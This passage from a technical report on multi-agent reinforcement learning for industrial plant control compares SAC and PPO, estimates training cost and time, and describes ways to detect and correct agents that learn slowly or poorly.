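The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is larger when the policy spreads its choices over more actions, and the algorithm adjusts the entropy weight $\alpha$ automatically. The entropy bonus keeps agents trying alternatives for longer. SAC also reuses old experience, up to a million steps in this study, while PPO discards each batch after training on it. Ballouch and colleagues trained both algorithms for 10,000 episodes with the same network sizes.

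| | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward per episode | 5,990.65 | 5,181.75 |
| Standard deviation over 20 evaluation episodes | 31.89 | 24.86 |
| Episodes before the reward levelled off | about 4,200 | about 3,500 |
| Training time | about 13 hours | about 12 hours |
| Mean production rate, machine 1 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Mean production rate, machine 2 | 0.742 | 0.772 |
| Range of battery charge | 25–60% | 10–90% |

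SAC earned 15.6% more reward than PPO. It produced slightly less on both machines, so the gain presumably came from the energy and coordination parts of the reward. A factory that values output above all might prefer the PPO policy.

The 809-point difference is far larger than the variation between evaluation episodes, but those episodes all test trained policies. Agents trained with different seeds can differ in quality, and the episodes do not measure that variation. The study also included no independent-learning version, so its results do not isolate the shared critic's contribution.

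Ballouch and colleagues regard the battery result as the clearest finding. They estimate that deep, frequent cycling, which wears out lithium-ion cells, could shorten the battery's life by 30–40% compared with shallow cycling. SAC avoided such cycling even though the reward contained no term for wear, and they attribute this to the entropy bonus. But nothing in the reward would stop another SAC run from cycling the battery deeply, so an operator who cares about battery life should add a penalty for wear to the reward.

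## Estimating and reducing the cost of training

Ballouch and colleagues needed 12 to 13 hours for one training run of a five-agent team. A project needs many such runs, because engineers have to try different settings, such as learning rates and network sizes, and repeat each with several seeds in case one yields a weak team. Someone also has to build the simulator and keep it accurate. The engineers' time probably costs more than the computing in most projects, but slow training limits how many designs they can try.

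### A formula for training time

If the runs follow one another on the same machine, the total time is

$$T = K \times S \times \left(\frac{N\,t_{\text{sim}}}{M} + U\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps in one run, $t_{\text{sim}}$ is the computing time one copy of the simulator takes per step, and $M$ is the number of copies running in parallel. $U$ is the time one run spends on learning updates, $S$ is the number of seeds, and $K$ is the number of settings.

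Suppose each step covers one minute of plant time and the simulator runs 1,000 times faster than the plant. Then $t_{\text{sim}}$ is 0.06 seconds. The table covers a run of ten million steps, excluding the learning updates.

| Case | Time |
|---|---|
| On the real plant | 19 years |
| One copy of the simulator | 6.9 days |
| 32 copies | 5.2 hours |
| 32 copies, 5 seeds | 26 hours |
| 32 copies, 5 seeds, 20 settings | 21.7 days |

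Running more copies of the simulator in parallel does not shorten the time spent on learning updates. If updates take two hours per run, a run on one copy grows from 167 hours to 169, while a run on 32 copies grows from 5.2 hours to 7.2. With 32 copies, the 100 runs take 30 days instead of 22, and no number of extra copies can bring a run below two hours.

Extra copies also give less than a proportional speed-up once they share processor cores. *ReForge* (2026), a study of algorithms that choose video quality during streaming, measured this on a 24-core processor that can run 48 processes at once. Speed grew almost in proportion to the number of processes up to 16, but 48 processes were only 24.6 times faster than one. If a plant simulator scaled the same way, 48 copies would finish the ten million steps in 6.8 hours instead of the 3.5 hours the formula gives.

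The estimated training time depends most on the simulator's speed. A detailed simulator that runs only 50 times faster than the plant would need 4.3 days per run on 32 copies, and 434 days for 100 runs. For the two-reactor plant, by contrast, Yao and colleagues' limit of 20,000 hours of operation takes 38 minutes on 32 copies at 1,000 times plant speed, or 2.6 days for 100 runs. A model with nine equations would probably run much faster than 1,000 times plant speed.

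Using more machines shortens training time without changing the amount of computing. The 100 runs use about 16,700 core-hours, so four 32-core machines would finish them in 5.4 days. At an assumed price of €0.05 per core-hour, the computing costs about €830. Three months of one engineer's work on the simulator, at an assumed €80 an hour, costs about €40,000. A commercial simulator may also need a licence for each copy, which would add to the cost of the runs and can change this comparison.

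### Published training times

Published runs last from minutes to several days, and the longest come from outside the process industries. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained seven agents, one for each road junction, with a multi-agent version of PPO. Training took about 60 hours on a 16-core PC, limited mainly by the speed of the commercial traffic simulator. At that rate, 100 runs would take about 250 days.

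Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent to choose which batch of wafers each machine in a simulated chip factory should process next (*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*). They limited training to two days of GPU time on recorded data and five more in the simulator.

Four other studies had shorter training runs. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) trained agents to keep a power grid within its limits, and *DCcluster-Opt* (2025) trained one to distribute computing jobs among data centres. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues, 2024) used a fast approximation of a small nuclear reactor. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial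 Assembly Lines* (Ali, Tirel and Hashim, 2025) gave each workstation on a simulated assembly line its own agent.

| Task | Agents per run | Experience per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | 1 | 90 shifts of recorded data, then 50 in the simulator | At most 7 days of GPU time |
| Traffic signals | 7 | Episodes of 30 simulated minutes | About 60 hours on a 16-core PC |
| Power grid | 1 | 500,000 steps | 15 hours on average over five seeds |
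| Factory with its own power supply (Ballouch and colleagues, SAC) | 5 | 14.4 million steps | About 13 hours |
| Data centres | 1 | 10 million steps | About 12 hours on 8 CPU cores |
| Nuclear microreactor | 1 | 1.2 million steps | About 1 hour on 20 processors |
| Assembly line with 15 workstations | 15 | 1,050 episodes | 25 minutes on a 6-core laptop |

The data-centre run is the closest check on the worked budget. The formula gives 21 hours for ten million steps on eight copies, and the real run took 12, so the budget is realistic for a fast simulator. The power-grid run took longer, even with one-twentieth as many steps. Each step took 108 milliseconds, compared with about four for the data centres, probably because the power-grid simulator was slower.

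Few papers report steps, seeds, hardware and time together, so closer comparison is impossible. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, for example, gives no training time for its sorting and pressing line. Published training times for teams of agents on chemical plants are especially hard to find. An engineer will learn more by running the actual simulator for an hour to measure $t_{\text{sim}}$ and putting that value into the formula.

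### Building the simulator, tuning and retraining

A plant may already have a usable simulator. NVIDIA's *Spotlight* describes a joint project with the industrial software company AVEVA in which an agent learned to control a distillation column in AVEVA's process simulator. Engineers already use that simulator to build training systems for operators. The companies report that the agent stabilised the column twice as fast as an operator working manually, but they give no training time or cost.

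Reusing an operator-training simulator saves much of the modelling work, but such a simulator only needs to run in real time. At that speed, a training run of ten million one-minute steps would take 217 days on 32 copies running in parallel. The simulator may also be least accurate in the unusual conditions that an agent visits while learning.

Tuning can multiply the training cost more than any other factor. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* compared 288 trained agents for a chemical batch process. Only 58 of them reached 99% conversion within five hours on all 50 test batches. Even the best agent that controlled the process directly, without the structure of an operating recipe, took longer per batch than the existing recipe. At the worked budget's 5.2 hours per run, 288 runs would take 62 days.

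A staged search takes less compute than testing every setting with every seed. The engineer can run each of the 20 settings once, then run the best three with four more seeds each. This takes 32 runs (6.9 days) instead of 100. However, a good setting may be dropped because its only seed was unlucky.

Another way to save time is to use an algorithm that tolerates poor settings. Zhu and colleagues (2022) observe that trial-and-error tuning takes up much of the time needed to get reinforcement learning working. They modified FKDPP so that the policy should keep improving even with badly chosen parameters. On a simulated vinyl acetate plant, the modified version learned a useful policy within a short, fixed training time under various settings, while the comparison method worked well only in a narrow range. If such a method reduced the search from 20 settings to four, the budget in the worked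 example would fall to 4.3 days. However, its cautious updates may take more steps than a well-tuned alternative, and the evidence comes from one simulated plant.

Engineers have to repeat part of the training work whenever the plant changes, for instance after they replace a catalyst or retune the loops below the agents. If the old settings still work, training five new seeds takes 26 hours on 32 copies. If they don't, the full search takes another 22 days. Either way, engineers first have to update the simulator, and the new team of agents has to pass its acceptance tests again. Much of the manual refitting therefore remains for agents that train in a simulator, because the simulator is itself a model. This limits the saving that Zhu and colleagues present, in which reinforcement learning replaces the manual work of refitting a controller's model when control gets worse.

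### Smaller agents

An agent with fewer actions can use a smaller network, which shortens training. Ali and colleagues' smallest assembly line has three workstations and five tasks. By their formula, a single agent has 336 ways to assign the tasks within the limits on how many each workstation can handle at once. With a separate agent for each workstation, the agents have 6, 26 and 6 options. The researchers reduced the width of each network layer from 258 neurons to 86 for PPO, and from 534 to 178 for deep Q-learning (DQN).

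| Assembly line | Algorithm | One agent | One agent per workstation | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workstations, 5 tasks | PPO | 21 min | 11 min | 48% |
| 10 workstations, 15 tasks | PPO | 79 min | 19 min | 76% |
| 15 workstations, 10 tasks | PPO | 105 min | 25 min | 76% |
| 3 workstations, 5 tasks | DQN | 66 min | 51 min | 22% |
| 10 workstations, 15 tasks | DQN | 186 min | 169 min | 9% |
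| 15 workstations, 10 tasks | DQN | 211 min | 165 min | 22% |

The paper describes the saving as up to 50% in one place and as nearly tenfold in another. The 50% figure matches the PPO results on the smallest line. The tenfold figure matches only a comparison between a team trained with PPO and a single agent trained with DQN, so it combines the effects of splitting the agent and changing the algorithm. On the smallest line, changing the algorithm was more effective than splitting the agent, since a single agent took 66 minutes with DQN and 21 with PPO.

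The comparison on the smallest line is the most reliable. On the two larger lines, the paper's formula gives a single agent more than ten billion joint actions, far too many for a network to have an output for each, so the single agents there must have used a reduced set. The study reports only one training time per case, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

The multi-agent teams needed more episodes than the single agents in every case (800 instead of 600 with PPO on the smallest line), but they trained in less time because each episode took less computing. With a slow simulator, the teams could take longer to train, because simulation time depends on the number of steps and not on the size of the networks.

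Splitting the agent also created a new problem, since the agents could choose the same task for two workstations. Ali and colleagues solved it with a central check, which applies the agents' choices one at a time to a copy of the simulated line and shows each agent which tasks remain. A plant could not depend on such a check if it uses several agents so that each section can run alone.

The same study also supports action masking. With masking, a single PPO agent found the best schedule within 400 episodes, while an agent that was only penalized for impossible actions never found it. Masking takes little computing, but a mistake in the mask can permanently hide a good action from the agent.

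### The heating study

The most quoted saving from multi-agent training comes from underfloor heating. Blad, Bøgh and Kallesøe (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Price and Comfort Optimization in HVAC-Systems*, simulated a Danish house with a heat pump and four heated zones. Each zone has an agent that opens or closes its valve, and a fifth agent sets the water temperature. Each valve agent receives its zone's temperature and some shared values, such as the weather. The water agent receives the valve agents' choices before making its own.

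The five agents settled on a good policy after about 180 days, 70% less than the roughly 600 days a single agent needed. Their final performance was almost the same. In a house with one zone, two agents and a single agent both took about 180 days, so the reduction came from dividing a larger problem.

These figures are days of simulated house operation, not computing time. The distinction matters less for an agent that learns in the house itself, as Blad and colleagues intended. A heating season in their simulation lasts about 280 days, so a single agent would need more than two seasons to train and the team less than one. When training in a simulator, the team probably saves less than 70% of the computing, because its five networks together have about twice as many connections as the single agent's network, so each round of learning updates takes more calculation.

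Other details may have favoured the team. The researchers ran each version once. The team could change both the valves and the water temperature at each step, but the researchers limited the single agent to changing one or the other because the full set of 240 combinations was too hard to learn.

The same reduction in training is unlikely in plants with a recycle stream. Blad and colleagues gave the valve agents separate readings because they considered the zones to have little or no effect on one another. The units of the two-reactor plant do affect one another, so its agents need more of each other's readings and have more to learn.

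### Sharing one network between similar units

Identical units can share one network and pool their experience. Peitz, Stenner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Distributed Control of Partial Differential Equations Using Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* on an equation that describes an unstable flame front. Eight agents, spaced evenly along the front, each read one local sensor and set one actuator, and all used the same small network.

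Training took a few minutes on a desktop computer. A single agent that controlled the whole front took about ten times as long to train and performed worse. The researchers also trained 80 agents on a longer front, then placed copies of the trained network at 200 positions on a front 2.5 times as long as that one. Performance hardly changed, even without retraining.

The method relies on the same physics applying everywhere. It tolerated a small variation along the front, but a reactor and a separator differ far more. In a plant, it would best suit rows of similar equipment, such as the cells of a cooling tower. Even there, one unit may foul faster than the others, and a shared policy will treat them alike if its inputs don't show the difference. The comparison with a single agent also overstates how well the method controls the system, since Peitz and colleagues found that a simple hand-tuned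 rule did almost as well on this problem.

### Surrogate models and faster simulators

A *surrogate model* is a fast approximation of a simulator, usually a neural network fitted to a limited number of simulator runs. The agent trains on the surrogate. Radaideh and colleagues used one for a microreactor whose power depends on the angles of its control drums. The agent has to keep the nuclear reaction steady and spread the power evenly over six parts of the core.

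Researchers ran a detailed physics code to generate training data for a surrogate model of the reactor core. They ran it for 250 sets of drum angles at each of three fuel ages, or 750 times in all. Because the core is symmetrical, the 250 runs at each fuel age gave 3,000 data points. The agent then trained for 1.2 million steps on the surrogate. Without the surrogate, those steps would have required 1.2 million runs of the physics code. If each run took ten minutes, an assumed figure, the 750 runs would take 5.2 days in sequence and the 1.2 million would take 23 years.

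An agent can learn to exploit a surrogate's errors, because training reinforces whatever earns a high reward. The microreactor agent trained with PPO brought the reaction to within 10 pcm of the target, where 1 pcm is one part in 100,000. The surrogate's average error was about 80 pcm, so that precision may not hold in the full physics simulator. An engineer should therefore run the trained policy in that simulator, add the results to the surrogate's data and train again.

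Radaideh and colleagues also needed a separate surrogate for each fuel age, which limited each episode to three steps. A surrogate for the two-reactor plant would have to predict the next temperatures from the current ones 500 times in a row. An error of 0.1 K per step in the same direction would add up to 50 K by the end of the episode unless the process damped it.

A faster simulator avoids the approximation. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) reports that simulators running entirely on a GPU cut the time to train robots on many tasks from days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores to hours on one GPU. Part of the speedup comes from running the simulation and the learning on the same chip, which removes slow data transfers between them.

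A GPU simulator saves time only when it runs very many copies of the plant at once. In *ReForge*, the GPU simulator needed about 1,000 copies to match one CPU core and 16,384 to match the whole 24-core processor. With 262,144 copies it was 11.7 times faster than that processor. If 16,384 copies shared a run of ten million one-minute steps, each would simulate only about ten hours of plant operation, compared with 217 days if 32 copies shared it. A disturbance that takes a day to travel around a recycle would not play out in ten hours unless the engineer started some copies in the middle of it. Most plant simulators would also need to be rewritten for a GPU and checked against the original.

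### Recorded data and existing controllers

*Offline learning* trains an agent on recorded data without running the simulator or the plant. Yeganeh and colleagues trained agents on about seven million recorded decisions from their simulated chip factory. The best agent raised throughput by 18% over processing batches in order of arrival. A simple rule that picks the shortest job raised it by 14%, and the margins of error overlap.

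Those records came from a policy that made random choices, which no real plant would allow. Real plant records mostly come from periods when controllers and operators kept the plant near the same operating point. An agent trained on such records can overestimate the value of rare actions, because the data contain too few examples to correct the error. Some methods deliberately lower the estimated value of these actions. In the chip factory, a method of this kind did no better than ordinary Q-learning with two networks, possibly because the random records covered a wide range of actions.

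Results for heating control are more encouraging and required less data. *Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Heating Ventilation and Air-conditioning* (Blad, 2022) reports that agents trained offline on 60 days of data came close to the best policy in simulation and cut heating costs by 19% compared with traditional control. The earlier team's agents needed 180 days when they learned while running the house. Blad then tested the method in two real buildings, but they were unoccupied and had floor areas of only 9 and 16 square metres.

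Engineers can also start training from the existing controller, which is called a *warm start*. The policy first learns to copy the moves of the PID or MPC controller, then improves by trial and error in the simulator. This should skip most of the early steps, when a random policy mainly learns to avoid disasters. The evidence for plants is indirect, so the project team has to measure the reduction on its own simulator. The copied policy may explore too little and stay close to the old controller. An untrained critic can also undo what the policy copied, because the policy is updated using the critic's poor early estimates. Training the critic for a while before changing the policy reduces that risk.

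*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) builds PID control, which plants already use, into the agent. The network chooses the tuning constants, and a PID layer at its output uses them to compute the control action. The network can be much smaller because it doesn't have to learn feedback control from scratch. However, the agent can only act as a PID controller with changing constants, which may rule out the coordinated actions that were the reason for using several agents.

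Warm starts are most useful for retraining, because the old team's policies already suit most of the plant. After a small change, such as a retuned loop, training from them may take a fraction of the original ten million steps. After a larger change, the old policies may keep the new team at an operating point that is no longer the best. Training one seed from scratch alongside the warm-started runs takes 5.2 hours in the worked budget and can reveal this problem.

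## Finding and correcting controllers that learned slowly or badly

When a training run ends, the engineer has one score for the whole team, but one agent may control its unit well while another still acts almost at random or has settled on a poor policy. Because the weak agent would be running real equipment in service, the engineer has to find out which agent is weak and why, then decide whether to retrain it, replace it or leave its unit under conventional control.

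### Why agents in one team learn unequally

An agent that controls a slow unit gets weaker evidence about its own actions. Suppose the two agents of the example plant acted every 18 seconds with a discount factor of 0.95, and that the reactors responded to a new target in 5 minutes and the separator in 20 minutes. The result of a reactor move would count for 43% of its full value, and the result of a separator move for only 3%.

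Slow agents often also have fewer decisions to learn from. In *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026), Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues trained three agents on a simulated steel plant with its own wind and solar power. One agent schedules the furnaces and casters every 5 minutes, another runs a hydrogen store every 15 minutes, and the third runs a battery every minute. In a one-day episode, the battery agent makes 1,440 decisions and the hydrogen agent 96. After 10,000 episodes, the battery agent has learned from 14.4 million decisions and the hydrogen agent from 960,000.

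Some agents can change the reward only slightly. In the separator reward from the start of this report, cutting the heat input by a tenth of its maximum adds 0.05 per step, while each degree above the temperature limit subtracts 5. If the reactors' agent sometimes pushes the separator over its limit, the separator's agent has to detect its small gain among swings 100 times as large. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the ratio between the swings and the gain, so a gain half as large needs four times as many.

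Some agents rarely get to practise. An agent on a standby boiler learns something useful only in episodes when the main boiler fails. If that happens in 2% of episodes, 10,000 episodes give it 200 useful ones. Workloads also varied between agents in *Scalable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Factory-wide Dynamic Scheduling* (Jang, Klabjan and colleagues, 2024). Its simulators use production data from an Intel chip packaging and test factory, with one agent for each production step. The researchers changed the set of products at random between episodes to encourage exploration, so some agents had much more to do than others.

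A capable partner can also stop an agent from learning. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem and attributes it to agents' limited view of the system. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that once one agent has a useful policy, a second agent's exploration tends to disturb it, so the second learns to stay inactive.

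In the example plant, suppose the reactors' agent learns first and earns −0.40 per step while the separator's target hardly moves. When the separator's agent tries a new target, the change disturbs the reactors and the reward falls to −0.60. A better operating point worth −0.30 may exist, but both agents would have to change their behavior to reach it. The separator's agent therefore learns not to change its target.

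### The climbing game

An agent that learns slowly can also cause a faster one to learn a poor policy. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, a small game in which this happens. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the same reward. In the example plant, each agent's actions could be three temperature settings.

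| | Separator: setting 1 | Separator: setting 2 | Separator: setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactors: setting 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Reactors: setting 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Reactors: setting 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both agents choose setting 1. Suppose the separator's agent has mostly learned to do so, but in a share $e$ of steps it still picks one of the other two settings at random, each equally often. The reactors' agent then earns on average

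$$\text{setting 1:}\quad 11(1-e) - 30\,\frac{e}{2} = 11 - 26e, \qquad\qquad \text{setting 3:}\quad 5\,\frac{e}{2} = 2.5e$$

The best setting and the safe setting 3 are equal at $e = 11/28.5$, or about 0.39. Setting 2 is much worse there, at about −16. If the separator's agent still acts at random more than 39% of the time, the reactors' agent does better with setting 3 and abandons the best one. With the roles reversed, the threshold is about 0.35, because the separator's agent earns slightly more from its own setting 3.

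The damage remains after the slow agent has learned. At the start, the separator's agent picks all three settings equally often. The reactors' agent averages −6.3 with setting 1, −5.7 with setting 2 and 1.7 with setting 3, so it quickly settles on setting 3. The separator's agent then learns its best reply, which is also setting 3, and the reward is 5. Next, the reactors' agent switches to setting 2, which raises the reward to 6, and the separator's agent does the same, which raises it to 7. The team stays there, although a reward of 11 is available, because either agent would get −30 by moving to setting 1 alone. If the separator's agent had learned first and chosen setting 1 in 70% of steps, the reactors' agent would have averaged 3.2 with setting 1 and 0.75 with setting 3, and the team would have reached 11.

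Large penalties make the problem worse. If the loss in the table is $P$ instead of 30, the threshold becomes

$$e = \frac{11}{13.5 + P/2}$$

With a penalty of 300, the reactors' agent abandons setting 1 once its partner acts at random in 7% of steps. Engineers often use large penalties to keep agents away from temperature and pressure limits, so they may unintentionally steer a team away from the best operating point, particularly when that point is near a limit.

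Claus and Boutilier tested a related game in which two joint choices earned a reward of 10, a safe one earned 2, and a mismatch brought a penalty. In 100 trials at each penalty, the agents became less likely to reach a best choice as the penalty grew. The agents could see each other's actions, but an agent that sees its partner's random choices still has to allow for them when it picks its own action.

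Current algorithms have the same difficulty. Bhustali and colleagues trained nine of them on the climbing game with 30 seeds each, for 2.5 million steps per run. Each episode repeated the game 25 times, so the best possible total was 275. Both single-agent algorithms that choose the two actions jointly always reached it. An algorithm that chooses the two actions separately always ended at 175, or 7 per round. Among the multi-agent algorithms, IACC-PS, which trains with a shared critic, usually ended at 175 and occasionally found the best choice. MAPPO did not reach the optimum, independent PPO behaved similarly, and VDN reached at most 150.

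The game has no plant state for a shared critic to use, so it is an unusually hard test for MAPPO. Bhustali and colleagues suggest another cause that would also apply to plants: the agents update their choices separately using the same estimate of how good the joint action was.

### What a shared reward hides

Agents that share one reward have identical reward curves, whatever each of them does. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that an agent behaving badly can still collect positive rewards that its partners earned. The agents can't easily work out for themselves which of them earned the reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that an agent generally has trouble telling its teammates' exploration apart from random changes in the environment, especially when its view is limited.

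The steel plant shows that a rising reward can be misleading. Paizulamu and colleagues normally gave each agent its own reward and its own critic. The furnace agent earned money for finished batches and paid for electricity, the hydrogen agent was penalized for slower power imbalances, and the battery agent was penalized for rapid changes in the power drawn from the grid. When all three agents instead shared one reward and one critic, the reward rose during training, but the plant completed far fewer than its daily quota of 54 batches. Making less steel also uses less power, so the agents could improve the electricity part of their shared reward while the furnace agent, the most important of the three, failed. Because the comparison changed the reward and the critic together, it is unclear which of them caused the failure.

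Jang and colleagues compared reward schemes in their factory simulator over 100 production plans. The baseline gave every agent the same reward, based on all the delayed lots. The table shows the average improvement over that baseline. The "leader" is an extra agent that sends each of the others a goal, in the form of a short list of numbers, at the start of every shift.

| Version | Tardiness | Completion rate |
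|---|---|---|
| Each agent rewarded for its own production step | 25% better | 14% better |
| Shared reward, with a leader | 20% worse | 8% better |
| Own rewards, with a leader | 7% worse | 7% better |
| Own rewards, with a leader and a fixed rule | 84% better | 33% better |

Separate rewards helped on average, but the standard deviation of the improvement in tardiness was 51 percentage points. Jang and colleagues conclude that every component contributed to the improvement, but adding the leader to agents with their own rewards reduced both average gains.

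The fixed rule made the largest difference. When an agent chooses to convert a machine to a product with no lots waiting, the rule converts the machine to the most urgent product instead, provided that the remaining machines can finish its current product. Otherwise, the rule leaves the machine as it is. Conversions more than tripled, but far fewer lots were late.

A rule like this also makes a weak agent harder to find, because the team's score includes the effect of the rule's corrections. The engineer should log how often the rule overrides each agent and test the team in the simulator with the rule switched off.

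Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) tried to detect weak agents automatically. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, they estimated whether each agent's observations had a causal link to the team's reward and penalised agents with no such link. They report better team performance and more capable individual agents. In a shorter paper, *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they name the technique they used to find the links as Amortized Causal Discovery.

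The method is less convincing for a plant with a recycle stream. The separator's temperature affects the reward whether the separator's agent or the reactors' agent changed it. An inactive separator agent could therefore pass the test because its instrument readings are informative about the reward.

### Curves for each agent

The simplest check is to plot the team's reward alongside quantities that each agent is responsible for. In the example plant, these could be product purity and heat use at the separator, and temperature deviations and heat use at the reactors. Plotting how random each agent's actions still are also helps because, as in the climbing game, this randomness can determine what the other agents learn.

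Paizulamu and colleagues published such curves for each of their three agents, with a physical measure next to each reward.

| Agent | Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnaces and casters | Batches completed per day | Rose quickly | About 54, the quota |
| Hydrogen store | 15-minute power imbalance left after the store acts | More than 140 MW | 55–65 MW |
| Battery | Reduction in excessively fast power changes | About 10 MW | 50–60 MW |

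The furnace agent's reward rose rapidly and then levelled off, and its validation score settled after about 10,000 episodes. The battery agent improved more gradually. It handles whatever the other two agents leave over, so its reward can also rise because the furnace agent has become steadier. The agents' rewards have different units, so their sizes can't be compared. The study doesn't mention repeating the training with other random seeds.

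The trained team bought an average of about $4,000 of grid electricity a day, compared with $9,900 under rule-based control of the same equipment and $3,400 under model predictive control (MPC). It exceeded the limit on power changes about 30 times a day, compared with 250 for rule-based control and 167 for MPC. All three learning curves looked normal even though MPC was cheaper, so learning curves cannot replace a comparison with conventional control.

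Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019) showed unequal learning directly in *CESMA*. They first trained one central controller that could see everything, then trained separate agents to copy its actions. The central controller supplied the correct action for every situation the agents encountered, so each agent had its own measurable error. In a navigation task with three simulated agents of different sizes and speeds, the big, slow agent had the largest error, the medium one came next, and the small, fast one learned quickest. The team's reward alone would not have revealed this order. The result comes from one simple task, but the method works wherever a good central controller exists. An engineer with an MPC controller in the simulator can compare each agent's actions with the controller's in the same way.

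### Replacing one agent at a time

The engineer can measure an agent's contribution by putting the old controller back on its unit and running the simulator again. If $J$ is the team's score, the contribution of agent $i$ is

$$D_i = J(\text{team}) - J(\text{team with the old controller on unit } i)$$

In the example plant, the old controller would be the PID loops with fixed temperature targets. Suppose the plant earns 100 with fixed targets everywhere, 112 with both agents, 103 when only the reactors go back to fixed targets, and 111 when only the separator does. The reactors' agent then contributes 9 (112 − 103) and the separator's agent 1 (112 − 111), so training has gained little on the separator.

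An agent may contribute little because its unit has nothing left to gain, and sometimes inactivity is correct, so a small contribution doesn't prove that the agent is lazy. In Bhustali and colleagues' four-component system, which needs only one working component, the best IACC-PS team repaired two components and let the two most expensive ones fail. The near-optimal central policy did the same. But the worst of ten runs with one of the single-agent algorithms maintained only one component, while the best policies maintained two.

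Retraining separates the two cases. The engineer freezes the reactors' agent and trains the separator's agent alone. If the score rises from 112 to 118, the separator's agent had more to learn. If it stays at 112, either the separator can add little to the score while the reactors' agent stays as it is, or both agents have to change together, as in the climbing game.

The replacement test can exaggerate or understate an agent's contribution. A reactors' agent that trained with a moving separator target may do badly with a fixed one, which exaggerates the contribution of the separator's agent. The test can understate contributions when units can compensate for each other. If each reactor had its own agent, replacing either one might reduce performance only slightly because the other would compensate, while replacing both would reduce it a lot. For such units, the engineer should also replace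 the agents in pairs.

### Pairing agents from different seeds

The engineer can also test the team by pairing the reactors' agent from one training seed with the separator's agent from another and scoring every combination. The scores below are invented to show a typical pattern.

| | Separator, seed A | Separator, seed B | Separator, seed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactors, seed A** | 112 | 110 | 84 |
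| **Reactors, seed B** | 109 | 111 | 82 |
| **Reactors, seed C** | 110 | 108 | 86 |

Seed C produced a poor team, with a score of 86, because its separator agent does badly with every partner. Its reactor agent is sound and scores 110 when paired with the separator agent from seed A.

Sometimes the original teams score well but every mixed pair does badly. The agents may all be competent but have learned different ways of working together. Bhustali and colleagues describe the basic problem, in which two agents do equally well if both go left or both go right, but worse if they go different ways. In the heating game from the section on training, one seed might produce a team in which the first reactor heats, and another seed a team in which the second does. Each team earns 2. Pairing the two agents that heat earns −1, and pairing the two that don't earns 0.

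Repair timing can also differ between seeds. In the best IACC-PS team, one agent repaired its component every five steps from step 7 and the other every five steps from step 4. An agent from a seed with different timing could repair at the same moment as its new partner, leaving both components to deteriorate together.

The tests take little time compared with training. In the worked budget, with 0.06 seconds per simulated step and 32 copies of the simulator, a test of 200 episodes of 500 steps takes about three minutes. For two agents with five seeds each, testing all 25 pairs takes about 80 minutes. Ten agents with five seeds each have nearly ten million combinations, so the engineer should start with the best team and swap one agent at a time, which takes 40 tests and about two hours.

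### How often a whole team is good

Teams of agents need more reliable training than single agents. If each of $n$ agents learns well with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent, all of them learn well with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$, all agents in a team of ten learn well in about 35% of runs.

| Agents | Runs in which all are good, if each is good 90% of the time | Success rate each agent needs for 90% good teams |
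|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 73% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% |
| 26 | 6% | 99.6% |

Independence is a strong assumption, because agents that share a network, a critic, a learning rate or a faulty simulator tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, all ten are good in 90% of runs. Dependence can also lower the share of fully good teams below what independence would predict, as when a capable agent leaves its partner with little to learn and so makes the partner more likely to fail. With a 90% success rate for each agent, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 90%, so the engineer should count the good teams directly.

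Estimating how often training succeeds takes many runs. If an agent is good in nine runs out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 56% to 99.7%. For teams of ten independent agents, the share in which all ten are good could then be anywhere from below 1% to about 98%. Training only a few seeds gives very little information about how reliable the training is.

Finding one good team is easier than making every training run succeed. If 35% of runs produce a good team, seven runs give a 95% chance of at least one and take about 36 hours on the worked budget. The engineer still needs a test to identify the good team.

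### Different learning rates and decision intervals

Engineers can give agents different learning rates, so that an agent on a slow unit makes larger updates and its partner makes smaller ones. The partner's behaviour then changes less while the slow agent catches up. They can also reduce the randomness of one agent's actions earlier than the other's. In the climbing game, the separator's agent should be choosing setting 1 at least 61% of the time before the reactors' agent settles on a setting.

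Paizulamu and colleagues' algorithm gives each agent its own learning rate. Their study shows that this design is workable, but not how much the separate rates help, because they didn't compare them with a single shared rate. A learning rate that is too high can make a slow agent unstable, because the agent has fewer decisions to learn from.

The same study offers a more specific technique for agents that act at different intervals. The simulator runs in one-minute steps. When agent $i$ holds an action for $\Delta$ minutes, training adds up the rewards over that period and treats them as the result of one decision:

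$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{m=0}^{\Delta-1} \gamma^m r_{t+m}, \qquad \delta = \mathcal{R} + \gamma^{\Delta}\, V(o_{t+\Delta}) - V(o_t)$$

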